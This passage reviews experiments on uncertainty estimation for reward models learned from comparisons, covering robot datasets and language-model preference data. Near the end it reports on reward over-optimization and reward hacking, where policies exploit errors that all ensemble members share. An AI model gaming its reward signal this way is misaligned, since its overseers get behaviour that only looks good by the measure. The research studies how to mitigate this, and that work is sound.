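The tasks came from D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes for offline reinforcement learning. The 12 datasets cover running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and a ball in a maze. A program compared 50-step clips by their true rewards and gave wrong answers 5 to 15% of the time. Each method started with the same eight comparisons and then received 60 more, chosen either at random or by expected information gain from a pool of 150,000 pairs.

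The score was the log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out comparisons. Zhou and Biyik summarized each learning curve by the normalized area under it. The table gives differences in this area over 12 random seeds, with p-values from one-sided bootstrap tests.

| Method | PreferenceEKF's lead over it, chosen questions | Its own gain from choosing questions |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | – | 0.01 (p = 0.077) |
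| Ensemble of five networks | 0.05 (p < 0.001) | 0.12 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | 0.25 (p < 0.001) | −0.02 (p = 0.825) |
| Laplace, all weights | 0.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.04 (p = 0.011) |
| Sampling of last-layer weights | 0.01 (p = 0.064) | 0.03 (p < 0.001) |

PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble, but not because of better question selection. Selection helped the ensemble far more, and the differences imply that PreferenceEKF would lead by about 0.16 if both methods used random questions. Part of the lead was already there after the eight warm-up comparisons, when PreferenceEKF often predicted much better than the others, perhaps because it had overfitted those comparisons less.

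Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) over the last layer did about as well as PreferenceEKF, but a run took 780 minutes instead of 12. Laplace took 355 minutes, and the ensemble took roughly five times as long as PreferenceEKF. With 60 questions per run, PreferenceEKF takes 12 seconds per question and last-layer MCMC takes 13 minutes, which is too long for an expert to wait. Much of this difference comes from retraining the network on all the labels after every answer. Bayesian REX avoids this retraining by freezing the features first.

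Five networks make a small ensemble. In a separate test with three seeds, Zhou and Biyik varied the ensemble's size and the number of posterior samples for the other methods. The table gives final log-likelihoods with standard deviations.

| Networks or samples | PreferenceEKF | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 ± 0.04 | −0.52 ± 0.06 | −0.77 ± 0.02 |
| 50 | −0.25 ± 0.05 | −0.51 ± 0.08 | −0.82 ± 0.04 |
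| 100 | −0.26 ± 0.02 | −0.31 ± 0.05 | −0.72 ± 0.17 |
| 150 | −0.22 ± 0.00 | −0.37 ± 0.07 | −0.63 ± 0.04 |

With 100 networks, the ensemble nearly caught up. Dropout mostly scored below −0.69, the score of a model that always predicts 50%, so it must have been confidently wrong on many comparisons.

Two further experiments came closer to an expert judging a real robot. The first used recordings from SOAR, a dataset of robot arms doing household manipulation, in which each episode is marked only as a success or failure. Zhou and Biyik paired successes with failures and counted the success as preferred. On the three tasks with enough pairs, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling predicted best. However, the reward models received only the gripper's position, rotation and opening. When the task was to move a mushroom to the table, they couldn't distinguish an arm that carried the mushroom from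 one that made the same movements without it.

The second experiment used crowd-sourced human comparisons on the 12 D4RL tasks. None of the methods fitted these comparisons well, and choosing which questions to ask didn't improve any method. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a single Gaussian belief can't represent. They recommend the method for learning from one person.

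### Similar policies from unequal reward models

To train policies, Zhou and Biyik labeled every recorded step with the average reward over the ensemble members or posterior samples. They ran implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those with high estimated value. The reward models trained on chosen questions all led to similar average returns over the 12 tasks, equal to or slightly below those from the true rewards. Even dropout and Laplace, which fitted the comparisons worst, produced competitive policies.

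This seems to contradict a natural argument for Bayesian reward models: better calibration exposes doubtful scores, so the policy should be less likely to learn behavior that the model overrates. The argument has three premises:

1. The stated uncertainty is calibrated on the unlabeled episodes.
2. The policy learner uses that uncertainty.
3. The learned policy depends on the rewards.

The evidence for the first premise is thin. Zhou and Biyik computed calibration error and Brier scores on one dataset, with three seeds. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error, but the ensemble with chosen questions had the lowest Brier score. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling also did better in plots pooled over all tasks. The held-out clips were appropriate for the test because they came from the same recordings that the policy learner used. But the test covered comparisons between 50-step clips,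 while the policy learner uses a reward for each step. Predictions can be certain for a total and uncertain for its parts, as in the earlier example of steps A and B. Epistemic neural networks, whose designers focus on joint predictions of this kind, were not in the comparison.

The second premise was false in this experiment, because the policy learner saw only mean scores. Two reward models with the same means and completely different uncertainty would have produced the same policy. This isn't necessarily a mistake. A policy's return is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its return under the average reward:

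$$\mathbb E_{r\mid D}\big[J_r(\pi)\big]=J_{\bar r}(\pi),\qquad \bar r=\mathbb E[r\mid D].$$

Someone who wants the best expected return and can't query the expert again needs only the mean reward estimate. Uncertainty matters for avoiding bad outcomes, or for offsetting the policy learner's tendency to exploit behavior that the reward model overrates.

### Policy learners that use the uncertainty

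Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave the uncertainty to the same policy learner, implicit Q-learning. They trained ten reward networks on 50 labeled episodes and scored each step of the unlabeled ones with

$$\hat r(s,a)=\max\Big\{\min_{j}\,r_j(s,a)-k\,\sigma(s,a),\;0\Big\},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the networks. The penalty weight $k$ is zero unless the unlabeled episodes have a lower predicted average reward than the labeled ones, and it grows with the gap. The table shows normalized policy scores for two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, when the labeled and unlabeled episodes differ in quality.

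| Robot | Labeled episodes | Unlabeled episodes | Zero reward for unlabeled | Predicted reward | Penalized reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

Hu and colleagues tested ten combinations of data on these robots, and the penalty beat the plain prediction in nine. It helped most when the labels came from expert behavior and the unlabeled episodes from random behavior, where the reward networks had to score states unlike those in their training data.

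The experiment supports using uncertainty, but not necessarily calibrated uncertainty. The formula for $k$ includes a hand-picked factor of 25, so an ensemble with standard deviations half as large could give nearly the same policies with a larger factor. The 50 episodes also came with a true reward at every step, about 50,000 labels in all. Policies trained on the true rewards (last column) did worse than those trained on penalized rewards in all four rows, so the penalty can't have helped just by making the rewards more accurate.

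Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, ran a cleaner test with very few labels. They computed one posterior over rewards with Bayesian REX, then trained one policy on the mean reward and another to maximize

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{r}\big[J_r(\pi)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J_r(\pi)\big].$$

The second term, the conditional value at risk, is the policy's average return under the worst $1-\alpha$ share of reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, a shortcut is worth 50 points with probability 0.4, 40 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.2, and −40 or −500 with probability 0.05 each. Its mean value is +5, but its average over the worst tenth of cases is −270. A policy trained on the mean takes the shortcut, and a more cautious policy goes around it.

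In a litter-collecting task with three comparisons, the mean-reward policy collected 1.6 pieces per episode and the cautious policy 8.4. The comparisons didn't show whether the robot earned points for litter or just for staying in the permitted area. The mean reward gave both about equal weight, so the mean-reward policy had little to gain from collecting litter. Many plausible reward functions penalized staying in the permitted area, and collecting litter was the only behavior that did well under nearly all of them. In another task, a robot arm had to reach a target with no evidence about whether one region was dangerous. After five comparisons, the mean-reward policy spent 13.5 steps per episode in that region and the cautious policy 1.7. The cautious policy also spent slightly longer at the target.

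These large differences come from a single posterior, so the second premise clearly matters. But each reward function was a weighted sum of two or three hand-chosen features, and the policies learned by trial and error in a simulator. For the litter task, Javed and colleagues also report the best value of $\lambda$, which someone without access to the true reward couldn't identify.

### Datasets on which wrong rewards work

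Shin and colleagues tested the third premise on 17 D4RL datasets. They compared policies trained on the true reward with three baselines: their constant-reward policies, policies trained with every reward set to zero, and a policy that acts at random. For each dataset, they divided the true reward's lead over the best baseline by its lead over the worst. On the medium-sized maze, the true reward scored 134.6 and the baselines scored between 30.5 and 44.8, which gives a ratio of 86%. Only five datasets reached 20%: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, a kitchen task, and recordings of a running robot acting at random. On all five hopper datasets, the ratio was at most 1.2%.

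The policy learner explains part of this. Shin and colleagues used advantage-weighted regression, which imitates each recorded action with weight

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{G-V(s)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $G$ is the return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ here controls how strongly the weight depends on the difference. If every reward is zero, all weights equal 1 and the algorithm simply copies the recordings. If every reward is +1, actions that led to longer episodes get more weight. The hopper's episode ends when it falls, so a constant reward teaches it not to fall. Implicit Q-learning weights actions in a similar way in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, so with zero rewards it also reduces to copying.

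In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true ones. On several datasets, the resulting policies outperformed both the recorded behavior and policies trained to imitate it, and a few outperformed policies trained on the true rewards.

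Their explanation involves both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms avoid actions that could lead to situations missing from the recordings. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently cautious algorithm approximately maximizes the given reward, whether or not that reward is correct, while staying within the recorded states and actions. If every policy that stays within them is good, the reward hardly matters. This happens when an expert produced all the recordings, or when recordings of failures stop early, so that an agent can keep to familiar situations only by avoiding failure.

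Implicit Q-learning was robust to wrong rewards in some cases. It still reached expert level when trained on expert recordings of two running robots, but not of the hopper. Rewards mattered more for datasets that mixed several levels of skill, and for a running robot whose episodes all lasted 1,000 steps. Training on an archive of cup-stacking episodes would be robust to a bad reward model if operators stopped recording whenever the arm made a mistake. If all attempts last 20 seconds, the reward model's scores have to distinguish the good ones from the bad.

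Zhou and Biyik also trained policies with zero rewards for reference. On most tasks these policies had roughly the lowest results, so the rewards had some effect there. But an average over 12 tasks hides differences on the tasks where the reward matters most. Shin and colleagues' results for the five reward-sensitive datasets show differences between reward models. The table gives returns averaged over three seeds, scaled so that 100 is the return with true rewards and 0 is the return of a random policy.

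| Dataset | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot, random actions | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

The ensemble beat dropout on all five. But when Shin and colleagues switched to conservative Q-learning, another offline algorithm, dropout did better than the ensemble, so the ranking of reward models depends on the policy learner.

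None of these studies tests the calibration argument directly. A direct test would keep the mean scores fixed and widen or narrow the stated uncertainty. It would need a dataset where wrong rewards give bad policies and a learner that penalizes uncertainty. If calibration matters, the version whose intervals match the observed errors should produce the best policies without any retuning of the penalty.

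### Asking questions that separate policies

A posterior can improve a policy even if the final training uses only mean scores, provided that it leads to better questions. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) presents a method that chooses questions to improve the policy. Suppose a robot can collect food along two promising routes. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one passes the apple and the other the corn. Rating the cherry and the pear would make the reward model more accurate without helping to choose a route. That choice requires only two questions, one about the apple and one about the corn.

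Let the vector $\mathbf f_\pi$ hold the expected number of visits to each state under policy $\pi$, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is then $\mathbf f_\pi^\top\mathbf r$, where $\mathbf r$ holds the rewards of the states. The method repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a candidate policy for each.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, that is, with the largest $\operatorname{Var}\big[(\mathbf f_{\pi}-\mathbf f_{\pi'})^\top\mathbf r\mid D\big]$.
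3. Ask the question whose answer would reduce this variance most.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.

With a Gaussian-process reward and numerical ratings, both variances have exact formulas. The formulas require the covariance between the rewards of different states, because the uncertainty about states that both policies visit equally often must cancel.

In the main test, a simulated swimmer or four-legged robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of behavior. The table shows regret after 20 ratings. Regret is the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

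| How the method chose questions | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement over the best clip so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Separating policies, 20 candidate updates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Separating policies, one candidate update | 7.6 | 12 |

All the methods in the table used the same kind of Gaussian-process reward model. Choosing the questions that give the most information about the reward function, as Zhou and Biyik do, was no better than choosing them at random. Choosing questions that separate candidate policies cut the regret by about 80% or more, although the final reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. This method first asked about clips near the start of the corridor, then about clips further along as its candidate policies learned to move, while the baselines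 spread their questions over the whole corridor.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulation that used comparisons, the method only slightly outperformed the one that seeks information about the reward. Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural networks, with a Laplace approximation over the last layer, and tested it on eight standard control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each. It learned good policies faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few tasks, including one with a running robot.

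Training the candidates takes most of the computing time. With frequent updates, a corridor run took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the baselines. The method also assumes that the agent can practice freely in its environment. With a fixed archive, each candidate would need its own offline training run. If the recordings favor one behavior regardless of the reward, the candidates may be too similar for the answers to matter. Lindner and colleagues didn't test that setting. They also didn't compare their posteriors with an ensemble, which could estimate the same variances from the differences between its members' predicted returns.

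## Bayesian models and ensembles compared on language-model rewards

For language-model rewards, an episode is a prompt with a response, and a label is usually a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The reward model almost always starts from a pretrained language model, so ensemble members have much more in common than small networks trained from scratch on robot data. Early results suggested that this similarity makes disagreement among the members nearly useless.

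### An early failure

At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons between summaries would take one person four years of full-time work. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of comparisons needed. They started each member as a copy of the same pretrained network with 417 million parameters, gave it its own random final layer, and trained all of its weights on a random half of the labels.

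The pool held 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, which people had already compared. To choose each label, a program drew 16 random pairs and revealed the human answer for one of them. Gleave and Irving compared random choice with three rules:

- **Closest to a tie:** take the pair with a predicted preference probability nearest 50%.
- **Disagreement:** take the pair on which the members' probabilities vary most.
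- **Thompson sampling:** draw one member at random and take the pair with the highest reward under that member.

None of the rules for choosing pairs to label significantly beat random choice over five runs, with either 1,024 or 4,096 labels. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so they could not explain the failure. People disagree about many of the near-ties, which makes those pairs a poor choice for labeling. The rule based on disagreement within the ensemble was supposed to avoid this problem.

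To test whether disagreement between ensemble members predicts error, Gleave and Irving trained a network on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and measured how far each prediction was from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, which they considered low.

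Even with a perfect posterior, the correlation between standard deviation and error size would be well below 1, because a large standard deviation makes a large error more likely but not certain. If half the pairs have twice the standard deviation of the other half, and the errors are Gaussian with exactly those standard deviations, the rank correlation is only 0.35. The low correlations are therefore weaker evidence against the ensemble than its failure to choose better labels.

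Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the weights stay close to their pretrained values, but this also limits how much the members' predictions can differ. They proposed pretraining several smaller networks separately but did not test this.

### Redundant questions

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same human comparisons and found a different problem. They put an ensemble of small networks on the features of a frozen seven-billion-parameter language model. They requested labels in batches of 320, up to a total of 24,000, because in practice many labelers work in parallel.

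Taking the 320 pairs with the highest expected information gain was no better than taking random ones. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct posts, many with several pairs of summaries. Only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in the first batch. Each pair from a repeated post looked informative on its own, but once one was labeled, the others added little.

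Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for posts unlike those already chosen. For a post $x$ with summaries $y_1$ and $y_2$, the score is

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\Big[\log D(x)-\tfrac1d\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big].$$

Here $U$ is the expected information gain. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the post's features to its 13th nearest neighbor in the whole dataset, so isolated posts score higher. $n(x)$ is the number of chosen posts within that neighborhood, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With the paper's settings of $\beta=0.01$ and $d=1$, the first chosen neighbor lowers a post's score by 0.01 and the second by another 0.005. The program updates the counts after every choice, so it can build a varied batch without retraining the ensemble.

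BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries equally well. For summaries of news articles, which were not in the training pool, it needed 68% fewer. With 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on the whole pool. The reduction on Reddit posts stayed at 31% to 33% with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Removing either term from the score made the results worse. Replacing information gain with closeness to a tie made them much worse, which fits the weakness described above, since labelers agree on only 60% to 75% of such comparisons.

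Disagreement between ensemble members can be useful even when they share one frozen pretrained network, as it was in Melo and colleagues' experiment once the duplicates were gone. Redundancy probably doesn't explain Gleave and Irving's result, however, because they chose each pair from 16 random pairs, which would rarely include the same post twice. The two experiments also differed in the size of the language model and the number of labels, and either difference could have affected the results.

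Redundancy is a smaller problem when one expert answers one question at a time, because the model can be refitted after each answer, which lowers the information gain of near-duplicates without an extra term. Melo and colleagues started with 320 labels, so their curves don't show what happens with 50. They tested the effect on policies only in a toy problem where prompts and responses were single numbers.

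### Four methods on the same data

Neither study compared ensembles with a Bayesian linear head. *RewardUQ* compares both, along with two other methods, using the same data and starting models.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on shared features | The heads |
| Adapter ensemble | Eight low-rank adapters, each with a linear head | The adapters and heads |
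| Dropout | 20 random patterns of switched-off units | The whole language model |
| Bayesian linear head | A Gaussian posterior over one set of head weights | The head |

The dropout method has no separate reward head. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The reward is then implicit in how much training changed the probability of a response:

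$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt},$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\lambda$ sets the scale.

*RewardUQ* adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison. This keeps every ensemble member's scores centered near zero, so that arbitrary offsets between members' scores don't look like disagreement.

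The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000), and a set made for the Tulu 3 language model (273,000). All tests used RewardBench. The starting models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter and dropout methods need more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models with up to four billion parameters. The researchers did not include distance-preserving networks such as Xu and colleagues' preference model.

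### A score for accuracy and confidence

To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval, its mean score plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation. It calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Suppose a model gets $T$ comparisons right and $F$ wrong, and is confident on $C_T$ of the right ones and $C_F$ of the wrong ones. Its ranking score is

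$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

A model scores higher when it is confident in correct predictions and lower when it is confident in wrong ones. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical models, each tested on 100 comparisons.

| Model | Right (confident) | Wrong (confident) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never confident | 70 (0) | 30 (0) | 0.00 |
| Always confident | 70 (70) | 30 (30) | 0.24 |
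| Confident mostly when right | 70 (35) | 30 (6) | 0.32 |
| More accurate, always confident | 80 (80) | 20 (20) | 0.40 |

When two models are equally accurate, the one with informative uncertainty scores higher. But a method can also rank first through accuracy alone. The last model's uncertainty is useless, yet it gets the highest score because it has ten more correct answers.

The score also depends on the width of the intervals. The researchers used two standard deviations on each side for the head ensemble and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian linear head. Changing these multiples would change the number of confident predictions and could change the ranking.

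Separate intervals also ignore the covariance between the two scores. Suppose two similar responses score 1.0 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. Intervals of two standard deviations overlap heavily, so the prediction counts as unconfident. But the difference between the scores is 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.13, so the first response is almost certainly better. A linear head can compute the uncertainty of this difference exactly from its posterior covariance, but doing so does not improve its place in the ranking.

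### The starting model matters most

The starting model and its size affected the results more than the uncertainty method did. The head ensemble and the Bayesian linear head did much better starting from a Skywork reward model. With a general-purpose Qwen model, they did worse than the adapter and dropout methods, which can adjust the features during training. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

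The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it trailed the head ensemble on UltraFeedback, so *RewardUQ* does not recommend one method for every case. The researchers tuned every method's settings on UltraFeedback, and the linear head did best on the other two datasets, so its settings may transfer better to new data. That would help someone with too few labels for tuning.

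Calibration differed little between the methods. Expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 for all of them. A second measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the model's upper and lower bounds on the preference probability. This error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the head ensemble on the largest Qwen model. Neither result is strong evidence that the methods are equally good, because the researchers had already rejected settings with high calibration errors on validation data, and a model can get a perfect score on the second measure by giving very wide bounds.

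*RewardUQ* uses 62,000 comparisons, so a linear head has many labels for each of its few thousand features. It doesn't test training on 50 labels, where the prior would determine most of the uncertainty. A good starting model would probably still help there, because 50 labels can't make up for features that omit what the expert cares about. The study also trained no policies, so it doesn't show whether a higher ranking score leads to better behavior.

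### The missing logistic weights

*RewardUQ* gives every comparison a weight of 1, instead of the logistic weight $p(1-p)$, when computing the curvature of its Bayesian linear head. This simplification affects the width of the head's intervals.

The correct weight is never more than 0.25, so in directions that many comparisons cover, the simplified standard deviation is at most half the correct one. An interval of half a simplified standard deviation on each side of the mean therefore extends at most a quarter of a correct one, and a Gaussian posterior puts only about 20% of its probability there. Directions without comparisons keep their full prior variance, so no single multiple of the standard deviation can correct the error everywhere.

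The printed formulas have another inconsistency that matters to anyone reusing them: the one for fitting the head uses the average loss over the comparisons, while the one for the curvature uses the sum. With 50 comparisons, the effective prior precision in the fit is 50 times that in the uncertainty estimate.

*Reviving The Classics* shows that the logistic weights help in choosing which comparisons to label. The researchers trained a small reward network on fixed text features from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. They then selected comparisons to maximize the determinant of the last layer's curvature matrix, with or without the logistic weights. They also tested selecting near-ties, pairs with large score differences, or batches with high information gain under a Bayesian network. A stronger reward model labeled the comparisons.

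The weighted rule ranked new responses better than the other rules did, and its results varied less across five runs. It was also better at picking the best of 500 responses to a prompt. Rounds of 125 labels worked better than rounds of up to 1,000, which supports refitting often when one expert supplies the labels. Like Cercola and colleagues, the researchers did not test an ensemble, so their results support the Laplace approximation only over simpler rules.

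### Policies trained with ensembles

Ensembles have a longer record in policy training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a larger reward model in place of human judgment and tested three ways of combining the ensemble members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Each almost always did better than a single reward model.

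In best-of-$n$ selection, the true reward didn't fall at large $n$ with the minimum or the penalty, but it fell with the mean when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalty reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a second, small penalty for moving away from the original policy. These findings held for different model and training-set sizes. Yang and colleagues later used the same kind of best-of-$n$ test for their Laplace approximation.

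The members of an ensemble may not need to be separate networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained policies with three full reward models and with three linear heads on one shared model. The policies reached similar true rewards in both cases.

However, in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles generalized better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, as Gleave and Irving had suspected. Ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking because even separately pretrained members sometimes made the same mistakes, and a penalty for disagreement can't remove an error that every member shares.

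*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses an ensemble to decide which responses to compare. Thirty language models answered each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the answers, and another language model judged which was better. The researchers then used the comparisons to train an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

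| How the rule picked the two answers | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely best answers | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst answer | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always one large and one small model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. Choosing the most uncertain preference made the policy clearly worse than choosing at random, and its small advantage for the reward model was within the noise. Asghari and colleagues succeeded with a similar rule, but their responses came from a policy that kept improving.

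Choosing answers that probably differed a lot in quality worked far better. The two rules that did this produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. Most of the gain seems to come from the difference in quality rather than the uncertainty estimates. Always pairing a large model's answer with a small model's produced equally good policies without an ensemble or a judge. However, this pairing gave the worst reward model in the table, so it would be a poor way to collect labels for scoring other episodes.

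DPO learns directly from the comparisons and never used the ensemble's scores as rewards, so the experiment doesn't test how well an ensemble scores unlabeled responses for policy training. The results also depend on the training algorithm. With two alternatives to DPO, random pairs performed remarkably well, but only when there were many.
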